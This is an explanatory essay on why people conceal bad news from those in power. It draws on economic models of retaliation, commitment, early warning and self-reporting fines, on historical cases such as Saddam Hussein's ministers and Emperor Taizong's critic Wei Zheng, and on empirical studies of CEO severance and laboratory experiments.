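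In a made-up example, 50 of 100 social scientists are biased. Sixty percent of the biased ones have a certain finding because they went looking for it, compared with 20% of the unbiased ones. If everyone who had the finding showed it, the dean would hear from 30 biased people and 10 unbiased ones, and would give each a 25% chance of being unbiased. Of the 60 people with nothing to show, 40 would be unbiased, or 67%. An unbiased social scientist who has the finding can therefore look much less biased by hiding it. If reputation matters enough, everyone hides the finding and the dean decides without it. In one of Orzach's examples, the dean and both kinds of social scientist would prefer the decision that the data support, but the social scientists still hide the data.

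The result depends on who is more likely to have the information. If unbiased advisers come across it more often than biased ones, disclosing it improves an adviser's reputation, and a strong concern for reputation then makes even biased advisers disclose everything. An engineer who finds cracks in a bridge during a routine inspection has less to worry about than one who drove out on a Sunday to look for them, because the director may suspect the second engineer of holding a grudge.

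Orzach also finds a remedy, which is to have advisers choose what they will disclose before they see the data and let the dean observe that choice. An unbiased adviser can then promise to disclose everything, and anyone who asks for an exception looks biased. When reputation matters enough, biased advisers make the same promise and the dean gets all the information. Researchers can do something similar by registering an analysis plan that lists the results they will publish, although Orzach notes that a journal or sponsor usually has to enforce it. A director could do it by requiring every engineer to photograph every joint each spring. The remedy can backfire when advisers care little about their reputation, because biased advisers can then commit to a selective policy that suits them better.

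This is a theory, and it is harder to say how often it describes real silence. Orzach illustrates it mainly with the economist Roland Fryer's allegation that Harvard colleagues warned against publishing data showing no racial disparities in the most serious police use of force. Orzach also cites a survey in which 91% of psychology professors said they were at least somewhat likely to censor themselves in publications. Those professors may have feared open punishment more than a quiet loss of reputation, but we cannot tell from the survey which fear was behind their answers.

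### A minister who answered Saddam Hussein

The best-known story about how fear affected the information Saddam Hussein received comes from 1982, when Iraq was doing badly in its war with Iran and Iran's leaders would not make peace while he was president. According to Musings on Iraq's *Review Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2023), the United States captured thousands of documents and interviewed former members of the regime after the American invasion of 2003. The resulting study, the *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), described the 2003 war as Saddam's senior officials saw it. Three of the researchers, Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, summarised it in a *Foreign Affairs* article, *Saddam's Delusions* (2006).

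By one account, Saddam asked his ministers for candid advice. The health minister, Riyadh Ibrahim, suggested that he step down temporarily and return once there was peace. Saddam had guards take Ibrahim away at once, and the next day the minister's wife received pieces of his body. The other ministers then all insisted that Saddam stay in power, according to Abd al-Tawab Mullah Huwaysh, a relative of Ibrahim who later ran Iraq's Military Industrial Commission.

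Other accounts agree that Saddam had Ibrahim killed but differ on almost everything else. In Historydraft's *Iran–Iraq War*, which gives no source, the minister volunteers the suggestion at a cabinet meeting. Saddam asks whether anyone agrees, and no one raises a hand. He then walks the minister into the next room, shoots him and comes back to continue the meeting. The government said it executed Ibrahim for negligence that had killed wounded Iraqis. Raseef22's *Tyrants Kill Their Victims Twice* calls this explanation a pretext and cites witnesses' recollections against it, but adds that many people still believe it.

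The *Foreign Affairs* version rests partly on interviews that former officials gave to Americans after their side had lost. The officials had an obvious interest in showing that nobody could have disagreed with Saddam, so the details are somewhat doubtful. But even if the official story about negligence was true, a minister who thought Ibrahim had died for answering a question honestly would be afraid to answer the next one honestly.

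Saddam could learn little from his ministers' unanimous support, because those who wanted him to go gave the same answer as those who wanted him to stay.

Saddam's officials later moved from silence to lying. Woods, Lacey and Murray report a senior official's allegation that the leaders of the Military Industrial Commission, which developed Iraq's weapons, told Saddam that weapons he ordered would be easy to build when they knew Iraq could not build them. When he asked about progress, the official said, they faked plans and designs. Lying may have been a reasonable choice for them, since refusing meant facing Saddam's anger that day, while a lie delayed it and might never be discovered. But it left Saddam worse informed than silence would have, because the fake designs gave him a reason to drop any doubts he had.

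## Why a promise not to retaliate is hard to believe

Saddam Hussein's ministers had good reason to distrust any promise of safety he made. A much milder person in power can also be hard to believe, because someone who plans to break a promise can use the same words as someone who plans to keep it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, helps show when keeping the promise is in the powerful person's interest.

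### A single conversation

Suppose an engineer has found cracks in a bridge and will deal with the director only once. Learning about the cracks is worth 10 to the director, who could gain another 3 by blaming the engineer for them. The engineer gains 2 if the director repairs the bridge but loses 20 if blamed. The director promises not to blame the engineer.

Once the engineer has reported the cracks, the director has gained 10, and breaking the promise not to retaliate would raise that to 13. A director who cares only about these gains will therefore break it. An engineer who foresees this expects to lose 18 by speaking and nothing by keeping quiet, and so says nothing. The director then gains nothing either, although a promise the engineer could believe would have left both of them better off.

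Most people dislike breaking their word, and a director who dislikes it enough to give up 3 will keep the promise. But when deciding whether to speak, the engineer doesn't know how much the director would mind breaking it.

### What the hearer stands to lose later

The hearer has more reason to keep the promise when other reports will follow. Let g be what the hearer gains by breaking the promise once, v the value of each later disclosure, and m the chance that other people learn of the breach. Let d be the weight the hearer puts on the next period compared with this one. This weight is lower if the hearer is impatient or may soon lose power.

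If they do learn of it, suppose that nobody ever tells the hearer anything again. The hearer loses v in the next period, v in the one after that, and so on. The total loss is dv + d²v + d³v + …, which adds up to dv ÷ (1 − d). The hearer therefore keeps the promise if

g ≤ m × d × v / (1 − d)

With v set at 1, the largest temptation that the hearer will resist is:

| | Others are certain to learn (m = 1) | One chance in five that they learn (m = 0.2) |
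|---|---|---|
| Hearer cares a lot about the future (d = 0.9) | 9 | 1.8 |
| Hearer cares less about the future (d = 0.5) | 1 | 0.2 |

The promise is weakest for the most serious disclosures. The temptation to retaliate depends on what the speaker has just said, but the limit on how much temptation the director will resist depends on the value of ordinary reports in later months. A director with a limit of 9 will put up with complaints about late deliveries. But if an engineer reports that the director took bribes from the builder, silencing that engineer might be worth 100 to the director. Seeing the director take complaints about deliveries well gives the engineer almost no evidence of how the director would react to the bribery report.

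Hidden retaliation is also hard to deter. Colleagues notice when a director sacks someone the day after a report, but they may never connect the report with a promotion denied two years later. A director who wants to retaliate can therefore lower m by choosing the slower method.

Hearers who will soon lose power have few future reports to lose by retaliating. If everyone knows the director's last day, this problem can spread to earlier months. The director has no reason to keep promises in the last month, so nobody reports anything then. The director therefore has no later reports to protect in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Uncertainty about the leaving date can prevent this. Some news also lowers d. A president who hears that the army is about to desert has less reason to care about next year's advice.

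The formula may make the promise look stronger than it is, because it assumes that one breach silences everybody for good. If people resume talking after two periods, the limit for a hearer with d = 0.9 falls from 9 to 1.71. If staff already say nothing, the hearer has no future reports to lose by retaliating, so the staff's distrust may be justified even when the hearer would have kept the promise in a more trusting office.

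### Honesty that makes next year harder

A hearer can harm a speaker without being angry or breaking a promise. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) studies planners who revise a firm's production targets based on its past performance. Firms respond by producing less than they could to avoid harder targets later, which economists call the ratchet effect.

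Suppose a factory can make 120 tonnes a year and has a target of 100. Each tonne over 100 costs the manager $1 in extra effort, and each tonne over the target earns a $3 bonus. The manager gains $40 this year by making 120 tonnes. The planner now knows what the factory can make and raises the target to 120, so the manager has to make the extra 20 tonnes every year for no bonus, at a cost of $20 a year. Two more years cancel the gain. A manager who expects to stay longer than that does better to make 100 tonnes and hide the spare capacity.

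Fiocco and Strausz (2014) attribute the same problem in regulated industries to the regulator's inability to make a believable promise that it won't later use what it learns about a firm's costs against that firm. A long relationship gives the hearer more reason to keep such a promise, but if the hearer has made none, the speaker has more years in which to regret being honest.

Even a limited promise can help. Laffont and Tirole (1988) describe a model by Baron and Besanko in which the regulator promises only to be "fair" to the firm in the second period. With that promise, low-cost and high-cost firms can reveal which they are in the first period, which they cannot do if the regulator can promise nothing.

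### Why a hearer may want to know less

Economists who design contracts often rely on the revelation principle. Under this principle, whatever a hearer can achieve with any system of questions and rewards, they can also achieve with one in which the speaker tells the truth. But the principle holds only if the hearer can make binding promises about how they will use the answers.

Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, extended the revelation principle to hearers who cannot fully bind themselves to a promise. They found that such a hearer can still ask a direct question and make honesty one of the speaker's best choices, but the speaker may sometimes choose to lie.

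The lies can even help the hearer. In *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication*, Bester and Strausz (2003) describe an employer who does not know whether a worker is slow or fast. The two types are equally likely, and slow workers find a high pace more tiring. The employer can promise a wage that depends on the worker's answer, but cannot promise a pace of work. After hearing the answer, it sets whatever pace is most profitable. Bester and Strausz calculate the profits of 27.5 and 28.7 below, and the other three figures follow from their assumptions.

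| How the employer learns about the worker | Employer's average profit |
|---|---|
| Every worker tells the employer the truth | 26.25 |
| The employer learns nothing | 27.2 |
| Workers answer directly, and half of the slow ones claim to be fast | 27.5 |
| Workers tell the truth to a go-between, who sometimes misreports it | 28.7 |
| Every worker tells the truth, and the employer can promise a pace | 40.1 |

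The employer does worst by learning exactly which workers are fast. An employer who is sure that a worker is fast will set a pace of 20. Fast workers foresee this, so they will not admit to being fast for a wage below 67.5. If half of the slow workers also claim to be fast, the employer cannot be sure that anyone who makes the claim is telling the truth. The best pace for that group then falls to 10, and the wage falls to 20.

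The go-between does better still by passing on about 20% of slow workers' answers as "fast" and all the others correctly. Without a go-between, slow workers will mix lies with the truth only if both leave them equally well off, which limits the wages the employer can offer. With one, the worker only needs to prefer the overall odds that come with an honest answer. This is an example of garbling, or deliberately loosening the link between a report and the response. It recovers only a small part of what the employer loses by being unable to promise a pace.

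In *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (2018), Doval and Skreta extended this idea to relationships that last many periods, in which the hearer can make binding promises about today's terms but not tomorrow's. They proved that the hearer can reach any achievable outcome through an arrangement in which the speaker tells the truth and the hearer receives only a probability. The hearer therefore also chooses how much to learn. For instance, a director could have engineers report to an office that tells the director only that a certain bridge has a 30% chance of a serious fault.

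This may work better for an employer setting the pace of work than for a director of bridges, who needs to know which joint to repair. The engineers would also have to trust the office not to pass on more than it should.

### When a binding promise adds nothing

Some hearers do not need to make a binding promise. According to *The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025), such a promise brings the hearer no benefit if, roughly, small changes to the hearer's best plan would not lead the speaker to respond in a way that is worse for the hearer. For example, a restaurant owner who hears that the compressor failed gains nothing by punishing the cook, and the cook will report it even if the owner might be a little less grateful than usual.

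Hancart also gives an example in which the hearer does need a binding promise. In a version about food inspection, 60% of restaurants have a fault that they can show the inspector or hide, and the rest have nothing to show. The inspector would like to close the faulty restaurants and approve the sound ones, but can also let a restaurant stay open with restrictions. To a faulty restaurant, approval is worth 1, restrictions 0.7 and closure 0.

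An inspector who can make a binding promise agrees to restrict, rather than close, any restaurant that shows a fault. The inspector approves a random 70% of the others and closes the rest. A faulty restaurant expects a payoff of 0.7 either way, so it is willing to show the fault. Without a binding promise, the inspector would close any restaurant that showed a fault, so faulty restaurants all hide their faults and the inspector restricts everybody. The first plan is fragile, because every faulty restaurant would switch to hiding if honesty became even slightly less attractive.

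### Ways to strengthen the promise

A public record of how the hearer has treated past speakers makes it more likely that others will learn of a breach. In the earlier table, raising m from 0.2 to 1 multiplies the limit by five. But naming the speakers exposes them to everyone else, and the record can only include retaliation that somebody recognised. A record with no retaliation in it may just mean that nobody has dared to report anything serious.

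A hearer can also declare in advance how they will respond. McClellan and Rappoport (2024), in *Signaling Good Faith*, model decision makers who want to look fair, such as senators during an impeachment inquiry. Some will judge by the evidence, and others are partisans who have already made up their minds. McClellan and Rappoport prove that decision makers follow a partisan agenda least often when they announce their exact standards before the evidence arrives. At that stage, a partisan will promise a lot to look fair, because the evidence may never require them to act against their agenda.

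A director could do something similar by publishing the penalty for each kind of mistake before anyone has one to report, and stating that the penalty will not depend on who reports the mistake. This works less well when the director can predict what people will report. A director who knows that most faults cost about $2 million to repair might promise an amnesty for anything under $1.9 million, which would exclude most of them. In the model, outsiders also see both the evidence and the decision, so the result does little to reassure someone who fears a quiet reprisal.

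Another option is to give the decision to someone with less temptation. Fiocco and Strausz consider handing regulation to an independent body that gives extra weight to consumers' interests. This eases the ratchet problem but makes some of the regulator's decisions worse for society as a whole. Fiocco and Strausz find the trade-off worthwhile when efficient firms are relatively likely. Similarly, a director could let a separate board handle all discipline. The board would have less reason to punish an engineer who had embarrassed the director, though it might know less about bridges.

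Delegation fails if the director can put pressure on the board. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2019) shows that a slight increase in such pressure can destroy trust, although it studies an official who wants to persuade people rather than one who wants to hear from them. In its example, the economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and a firm will make a large investment only if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good. If the central bank reports truthfully two-thirds of the time and otherwise gives in to government pressure and reports that the economy is good, a good report is right 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 75% of the time. If the bank gives in even slightly more often, good reports can no longer persuade the firm to make the large investment.

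Speakers have thresholds too. If the engineer would report cracks only when the chance of losing their job was below 10%, they would speak to a board that gave in to the director 9% of the time, but not if it gave in 11% of the time.

With outside enforcement, a hearer who retaliates risks a penalty as well as the loss of future reports. If a court has a chance q of catching the breach and imposing a penalty F, the hearer's limit rises by q × F. For a director with d = 0.5 and m = 1, a one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 50 raises the limit from 1 to 6. A penalty can also deter a director who is about to retire, as long as the court can still collect it. But reprisals that colleagues fail to notice often cannot be proved in court either. Making the employer prove that it had good grounds, as EU law does, helps, but it does nothing for the subjects of an absolute ruler, who has no court above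 him.

A rule can bind a hearer too tightly. Iakovlev (2026), in *Adversarial Elicitation*, considers speakers who want the same thing whatever the truth is, such as an engineer who always wants the largest possible repair budget. If a fixed rule settles every case, the hearer cannot count on learning anything from the engineer's reports. Iakovlev finds that the hearer can guarantee a better result by following the rule in most cases and using judgement in a few, because the engineer then has to consider what the hearer will conclude from each report. The paper mainly applies this to automated decisions, such as those on bail and loans, with people deciding some of the cases. Iakovlev does not study retaliation, so the finding does not support leaving a director free to punish engineers. It does suggest combining a binding promise not to punish them with freedom for the director to decide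 what to repair.

### Machiavelli's counsellors and Taizong's critic

In *The Prince*, Machiavelli advises a prince to let a chosen few speak freely, but only on what he asks. The prince should question them about everything and listen patiently. The plan relies heavily on incentives, since each counsellor should know that the more freely he speaks, the more the prince will favour him. Machiavelli thought that men "will always prove untrue to you unless they are kept honest by constraint".

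The formula helps to explain some advantages of a small circle. The prince hears from the same men repeatedly, so he has a lot to lose by frightening them. If he punishes one of them, the others will notice that the man is missing from the next meeting. But Machiavelli constrains only the counsellors, not the prince. Elsewhere in *The Prince* he argues that a ruler need not keep a promise once keeping it would harm him, which gives a counsellor reason to doubt a promise not to retaliate. He also concedes that a prince who is not wise himself will never take good advice, so his scheme depends on what kind of man the prince is.

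Emperor Taizong, who ruled China from 626 to 649, is famous for tolerating the criticism of Wei Zheng. Wei had served Taizong's elder brother, the crown prince, and had urged him to kill Taizong. Taizong killed the crown prince first, then summoned Wei and demanded to know why he had turned the brothers against each other. Wei replied that the crown prince would have escaped this disaster if he had listened. Taizong gave him a post, and Wei went on criticising him for about 17 years. The first item in Wang's *魏鄭公諫錄*, a collection of Wei's criticisms, is about Taizong breaking his promise of a tax exemption, which he had announced on taking the throne before ordering people to pay. In one story, the emperor came back from court shouting that he would kill Wei, and the empress put on her ceremonial robes to congratulate him on having such an honest official.

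Other officials spoke frankly too. 黄 and 余 (2023), in *赵翼论“贞观中直谏者不止魏徵”*, examine the Qing historian Zhao Yi's list of fifteen more critics. Taizong rewarded some of them richly and gave others nothing. He sometimes lost his temper but took the advice. Most of the examples come from the early and middle years of his reign.

When Wei died in 643, Taizong said he had lost a mirror. He composed the inscription for Wei's monument, and he had already promised one of his daughters to Wei's son. Later that year he uncovered a plot involving his heir. It brought down two men Wei had recommended for high office, and Taizong began to suspect Wei of having built a faction. He also learned that Wei had given a court historian a record of his criticisms. Taizong called off the marriage and had the monument destroyed. In 645 he fought a failed war against Goguryeo, a kingdom in Korea and Manchuria, and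 said afterwards that Wei would have stopped him. He then had the monument restored.

Taizong turned on Wei only when Wei had no more advice to give, but the emperor still had reason not to retaliate, because living officials were watching. The suspected faction also seems to have angered him at least as much as the criticism. His resentment of the record that Wei gave the historian is more revealing. The record would have let later generations judge how well the emperor took advice, and that kind of publicity makes a ruler's promise easier to believe.

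The surviving sources probably flatter Taizong. McMullen (2013), in *The Big Cats Will Play*, points out that they come from scholars who had every reason to stress how closely the emperor listened to scholars. One of them, Wu Jing, compiled the best-known collection around 729, under a later emperor who faced many of the same problems. It records 86 occasions when Taizong addressed his attendant officials as a group. Nearly a quarter date from the first two years, only ten come after 642 and none after 645. The count is a rough measure, but it fits what Wei told Taizong in 638, that he had become less willing to hear dissent.

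A secure hold on the throne gave Taizong more years to benefit from honest advice, which should have made his promise more believable. But a ruler who feels secure may also decide he no longer needs advice. In the formula, v can fall faster than d rises.

### Character and how to judge it

Good character reduces the temptation to retaliate. A hearer who has no wish to punish anyone gains nothing by breaking the promise, even if nobody would find out. This matters most for hidden reprisals and for dislike, which no court can forbid. MacIver's *Being safe for others*, a blog post on helping people grow, treats being safe to confide in as a skill people can learn. For MacIver, the essential part is not reacting badly, especially not judgementally, when people reveal things they have been hiding. MacIver suggests learning to manage one's reactions, and admitting when one cannot help instead of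 trying and getting defensive.

MacIver also accepts that anyone would react badly if a friend confessed to a terrible crime. Character, like reputation, is therefore least reliable when the disclosure is most serious. A person's character can also change, as Wei thought Taizong's had.

A speaker has to infer a hearer's character from what the hearer does. Suppose half of all directors would keep a promise not to retaliate whatever the temptation, and the other half would keep it only when it benefits them. Both kinds keep the promise when a complaint is minor, so a director who has taken twenty minor complaints well is still only 50% likely to be the first kind.

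Suppose the engineer learns that this director once kept a promise when breaking it would have benefited the director. If a calculating director would have broken it nine times out of ten, the chance that this one is trustworthy rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 91%. The chance of retaliation for a similarly tempting disclosure falls from 45% to about 8%, which is low enough for the engineer with the 10% limit to speak.

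The best people to ask may be those who are no longer useful to the director. An engineer who reported an embarrassing fault, changed jobs and later needed a reference can say whether the director wrote a fair one. But the director may have written it knowing that former colleagues talk. How the director acted when expecting nobody to find out would be better evidence, but the engineer will seldom hear about it.

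## Rewarding early warning without excusing bad work

Once people believe a promise not to punish bad news, they may put in less effort. Suppose a director never holds a failing project against anyone who admits early that it is failing. An engineer who knows this could do very little for six months, announce that the project is in trouble and get the same treatment as a colleague who worked hard and was unlucky. A director who cannot watch people work has no way to tell the two apart.

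The director still needs early warning that something is likely to fail, while there is time to act. The economists Levitt and Snyder (1997) worked out in *Is no news bad news?* when an employer can get honest warnings without reducing employees' effort, and how to balance honesty against effort when that isn't possible.

### One project from contract to outcome

Suppose the engineer spends a year developing a sensor that detects cracks in bridges. The amounts below are made up and in thousands of dollars. The director first offers a contract that sets the engineer's pay for every way the project might end. The pay can never fall below 50, perhaps because the engineer could earn 50 elsewhere. The engineer then decides whether to work hard, which the director cannot see. Hard work is unpleasant, and the engineer would want an extra 6 to do it.

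After some months, only the engineer learns how likely the sensor is to work. The engineer reports this chance to the director, truthfully or not, and the director decides how to respond. Unless the director cancels the project, both of them eventually see whether the sensor works, and the director pays the engineer.

Hard work makes good prospects more likely but doesn't guarantee them:

| What the engineer learns | Chance of success | Projects out of 100 if engineers work hard | Projects out of 100 if they coast |
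|---|---|---|---|
| The project is going well | 0.8 | 85 | 45 |
| The project is going badly | 0.2 | 10 | 20 |
| The project is hopeless | 0 | 5 | 35 |

The average chance of success is 0.7 with hard work and 0.4 without it.

### When a warning costs nothing extra

Suppose first that the director will let every project run to the end. The director pays 50 if the sensor fails and a higher wage if it works. Hard work raises the chance of earning the higher wage by 0.3, so the two wages must differ by at least 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20, which makes the higher wage 70. An engineer who works hard expects to earn 64, and one who coasts expects to earn 58.

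An engineer loses no pay by telling the truth under this contract, because pay doesn't depend on the engineer's report. An engineer who says the project is going badly still earns 70 if the sensor works and 50 if it doesn't.

The director can still use the warning. Suppose the director can pay 30 to reserve another firm's sensor, which will be worth 50 if the engineer's sensor fails and nothing if it works. If the engineer reports a 0.2 chance of success, the reservation is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40 on average, so the director should buy it. If the engineer reports a 0.8 chance, it is worth only 10, so the director shouldn't. Either way, the engineer finishes the project and the director sees the result. Levitt and Snyder prove that an employer can get honest warnings at no extra cost as long as the employer's response doesn't affect the project's outcome.

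The director penalises failure but not early warning of it, so an engineer who makes little effort gains nothing by confessing early. This is a good answer to the worry about bad work. Some experimental evidence supports relying on outcomes in this way. In *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility*, Hoppe and Schmitz (2018) had 754 participants negotiate contracts, and most of them overcame the problem of hidden effort when pay could depend on the outcome.

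However, the contract is harsh on an engineer who works hard but is unlucky, which happens three times in ten. It also pays the engineer the same whether or not they speak up, so they may keep quiet out of reluctance to give bad news. In practice, the director might need to add a small reward for speaking up.

### What cancelling the project changes

Suppose a working sensor is worth 200 to the director and a failed one costs 60. A project with a 0.2 chance of success is worth 0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 60 = −8 before the engineer's pay, so the director would like to cancel it. But then nobody finds out whether the sensor would have worked, which is the director's only evidence of how hard the engineer tried.

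An engineer who sees a 0.2 chance of success and says nothing expects to earn 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 54. The director must therefore pay at least 54 for a cancelled project, or the engineer will do better by claiming that all is well.

However, engineers with hopeless projects will collect the 54 too. Staying silent would earn them only 50, so they can claim that their chance is 0.2, and once the director has cancelled the project nobody can prove otherwise. Hopeless projects are seven times as common among engineers who coast, so most of this extra money rewards coasting. An engineer who works hard now expects 0.85 × 66 + 0.15 × 54 = 64.2, and one who coasts expects 0.45 × 66 + 0.55 × 54 = 59.4. The difference has shrunk from 6 to 4.8, too little to make hard work worthwhile.

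To restore it, the director has to raise the success wage to 75. That makes silence more attractive as well, so the payment for a cancelled project has to rise to 55. The director's choices then look like this, with pay for failure at 50 throughout:

| Projects the director cancels | Pay for success | Pay if cancelled | Engineer's average pay | Director's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | – | 64 | 58 |
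| Hopeless ones only | 70 | 50 | 64 | 61 |
| Hopeless ones and those going badly | 75 | 55 | 67.75 | 58.05 |

In the last row, an engineer who gives warning earns more than one who says nothing and fails, but much less than the 70 that an engineer with a promising project can expect. Levitt and Snyder find that the best contract always pays most for success, less for an honest warning and least for an unannounced failure. Rewarding candour means the employer must pay more to motivate hard work, and an employer who can cancel projects may settle for less effort.

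Simester and Zhang (2010) argue in *Why Are Bad Products So Hard to Kill?* that companies developing new products face the same conflict. Rewarding managers for dropping a weak product undermines the reward for success, so a firm must either pay even more for success or keep investing in some products that few people will buy.

### Why the director should let some losing projects run

The director does best in the table by cancelling only the hopeless projects. This costs no extra pay, because an engineer with no chance of success expects only 50 anyway. Letting a project with a 0.2 chance of success continue loses 8, but only one project in ten is like this, so the average loss is 0.8, while cancelling these projects too would add 3.75 to the average wage.

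Levitt and Snyder prove a more general version of this. An employer always gains by cancelling some projects, but an employer who wants employees to work hard should never cancel every project that looks like a loss. Cancelling a project near the break-even point saves very little money and still weakens the employee's reason to work hard.

The director therefore wants to promise in advance to continue projects that are going badly. But when an engineer reports a 0.2 chance, continuing will cost the director an expected 8 on the project and 54 in pay, while cancelling costs only 50. Breaking the promise saves the director 12 and costs the engineer 4, so an engineer who expects the director to break it will report that the project is going well. A promise not to retaliate is hard to believe for the same reason, because the person making it has difficulty binding themselves to keep it.

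The director can avoid the temptation by letting the engineer decide whether to cancel. If the engineer is paid 70 for success and 50 otherwise, she prefers to continue when the project has a 0.2 chance of success, and she loses nothing by stopping when it has none. Levitt and Snyder show that handing over the decision works as well as a binding promise. They also mention less formal arrangements, such as moving a team off site with its own budget or having a boss who is too busy to interfere.

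Some directors can neither make the promise nor let someone else make the decision. To hear the truth about every project, such a director must offer 75 for a success and 55 for a cancelled project. The director then gains 58.05, barely more than the 58 from never asking. Levitt and Snyder find that, with other numbers, the employer does better without early warning.

Their analysis of this case compares exact, truthful reports with no useful reports at all. The director in the example could also choose something in between, by paying 50 for a cancelled project and accepting that engineers will admit only to hopeless ones. Engineers whose projects have a 0.2 chance of success will say nothing, and the director will let those projects run because they look like the good ones. The director again gains 61, and doesn't need to promise not to cancel the 0.2 projects, since nothing distinguishes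 them from the good ones.

Another remedy is to cancel most of the projects that engineers report as going badly but let a few run as a test. Suppose the director continues one in a hundred of them and pays 2,050 if one succeeds. An engineer whose project has a 0.2 chance of success expects 50 + 0.01 × 0.2 × 2,000 = 54, while one with a hopeless project still expects 50. Engineers still have a reason to work hard, and the director avoids nearly all the losses. In theory this is very close to the ideal, but the engineer would rely on a tiny chance of a $2 million bonus, which few people would accept as pay and not every director could afford.

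### Smaller fines for people who own up

A fault that has already happened is easier to deal with. The cook who left the cold room open had a reason to keep quiet, because anyone who confessed was sure to be fined $100, while someone who said nothing had only a one in ten chance of being fined.

Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) shows how to remove this reason for silence. The owner should charge a cook who confesses $10, or slightly less, and keep the $100 fine for cooks who say nothing and get caught. This preserves the incentive to be careful, because a cook deciding whether to bother with the latch still expects to lose about $10 for neglecting it, whether he plans to confess or stay silent.

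Confessions also save money on looking for culprits. Suppose a health authority inspects 10% of 1,000 restaurants at $200 each, and 300 of the restaurants have a fault. If all 300 confess, it inspects only 10% of the other 700, so it makes 70 inspections instead of 100 and saves $6,000. But it also has to collect 300 small fines instead of 30 large ones, and if each fine costs more than about $22 to process, there is no saving. There may also be no saving where one officer watches many people at once, as at a busy junction, because the officer has to be there even if some drivers confess.

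The discount should depend on how much the authority already knows. Kaplow and Shavell suggest a large discount for someone who confesses when there is little evidence and a small one when the case is nearly complete. If the owner has found the warm meat and has a 60% chance of tracing the cook, a cook who confesses should pay $60.

A cook who admits mishandling meat gets a lighter penalty than one who made the same mistake and hid it. This need not be unequal treatment, because the second cook also left the meat for customers to eat.

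A lighter penalty for confessing need not make people careless, but paying people when their project is cancelled does weaken their reason to work. This is because the owner learns from the cook's confession what the cook did wrong, while the director learns from the engineer's warning that the project is in trouble, but not whether the engineer caused it.

The cook's discount can still weaken deterrence if, after making the mistake, the cook learns more about the risk of being caught. Feess and Sarel (2021), in *Optimal Fine Reductions for Self-Reporting*, point out that offenders can plan to confess for the lower fine only if the risk turns out to be high. Suppose the chance of being caught is 1% on half of all nights and 19% on the other half, and the cook finds out which kind of night it was the next morning. The cook will keep quiet after low-risk nights, losing $1 on average, and confess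 for $10 after high-risk ones. Leaving the door open now costs the cook $5.50 on average instead of $10.

Many people will not confess even when asked. In *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling*, Friesen and Gangadharan (2012) had 115 participants run an imaginary business that sometimes caused accidents. They set the fines so that hiding an accident was cheaper on average than reporting it. Participants who could choose whether to file a report disclosed 10% of their accidents. Those who had to file one, and so had to lie to hide an accident, disclosed 20%. Only 4% of participants always told the truth, and around half never reported an accident.

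The experiment does not show how people would respond to a generous discount for confessing, because participants never gained by confessing. But it suggests that an owner may learn more by having every cook sign a nightly statement about the door than by inviting cooks to come forward. Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were often too small, and noted that some people underestimate the risk of being caught or know that it is low.

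### Evidence from companies and laboratories

Levitt and Snyder thought their model was too simplified, and the data too scarce, for a direct test. The engineer in the model cares only about average pay from a single project and knows the exact chance of success. Real people dislike risk, and someone who admits a project is failing may also lose their reputation or career.

Severance pay for chief executives provides an indirect test. A chief executive who reveals that a company is doing badly may lose the job, and severance pay covers part of the loss, much like the engineer's payment for a cancelled project. *Ex Ante Severance Agreements and Timely Disclosures of Bad News* (Ling, 2012) used 6,986 annual records of American companies from 1993 to 2006 to check how quickly bad news that had lowered a company's share price also appeared in its reported earnings.

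Bad news appeared sooner when the chief executive had only an ordinary severance agreement, which pays out after most dismissals. The link was stronger when more of the chief executive's pay depended on performance. Ling found no such link for agreements that pay out only after a takeover. That makes sense, because those agreements don't protect a chief executive whose own board dismisses them over bad results. Ling also found no link for chief executives with both kinds of agreement, which is harder to explain, though they made up less than 1% of the records.

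Severance agreements usually pay nothing to a chief executive whom the board dismisses for cause, which often includes wilful misconduct and failure to perform duties. Ling warns that the link between these agreements and earlier bad news may not be causal. Companies choose whom to offer severance, and a board that values openness might offer it and also hear bad news sooner for other reasons.

*Do Career Concerns Affect the Delay of Bad News Disclosure?* (Baginski, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) found that chief executives with more to fear for their careers delayed bad news for longer, but those who would receive a large enough payment on dismissal did not delay it. Terry College of Business' *The softer side of severance pay* puts the necessary payment at three to four times annual compensation. University of Georgia's *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news*, an account of an earlier version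 of the study, puts it at about $8 million, or nine times a typical salary. The multiples may differ partly because salary is only one part of a chief executive's compensation.

Even then, severance does not get everyone to disclose bad news. *Does Ex Ante Severance Pay Affect the Timeliness of Bad News Disclosure?* reports that it had no such effect on the quarter of managers who had the most to lose by leaving, in money and in other ways. A director who calculates the engineer's payment from wages alone may therefore offer too little.

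The severance studies measured when bad news came out, but not whether protected executives worked less. *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) comes closer to testing this, with a laboratory experiment in which 379 participants ran computerised lemonade stands for 20 rounds. Each participant inherited a strategy that worked fairly well, but the best strategy required moving the stand and changing the recipe, which meant risking some bad rounds first.

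Among participants who received a share of the profits from every round, 40% ended in the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage. The figure was 80% among those who received a share of the profits from the last ten rounds only, and so lost no pay for early failures. This group also kept more careful notes than those on a fixed wage, with 82% recording their choices and profits compared with 55%. Protection from early failure did not make them lazy, because their pay still depended on later profits.

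Ederer and Manso then told some participants on this last contract that the game would end after ten rounds if their early profits were too low. Only 45% of them found the best location. When they added a payment for anyone whose game ended early, 65% did. The experiment supports protecting people who try something and fail, but nobody in it had to report bad news, so it provides little evidence about whether they would admit the failure.

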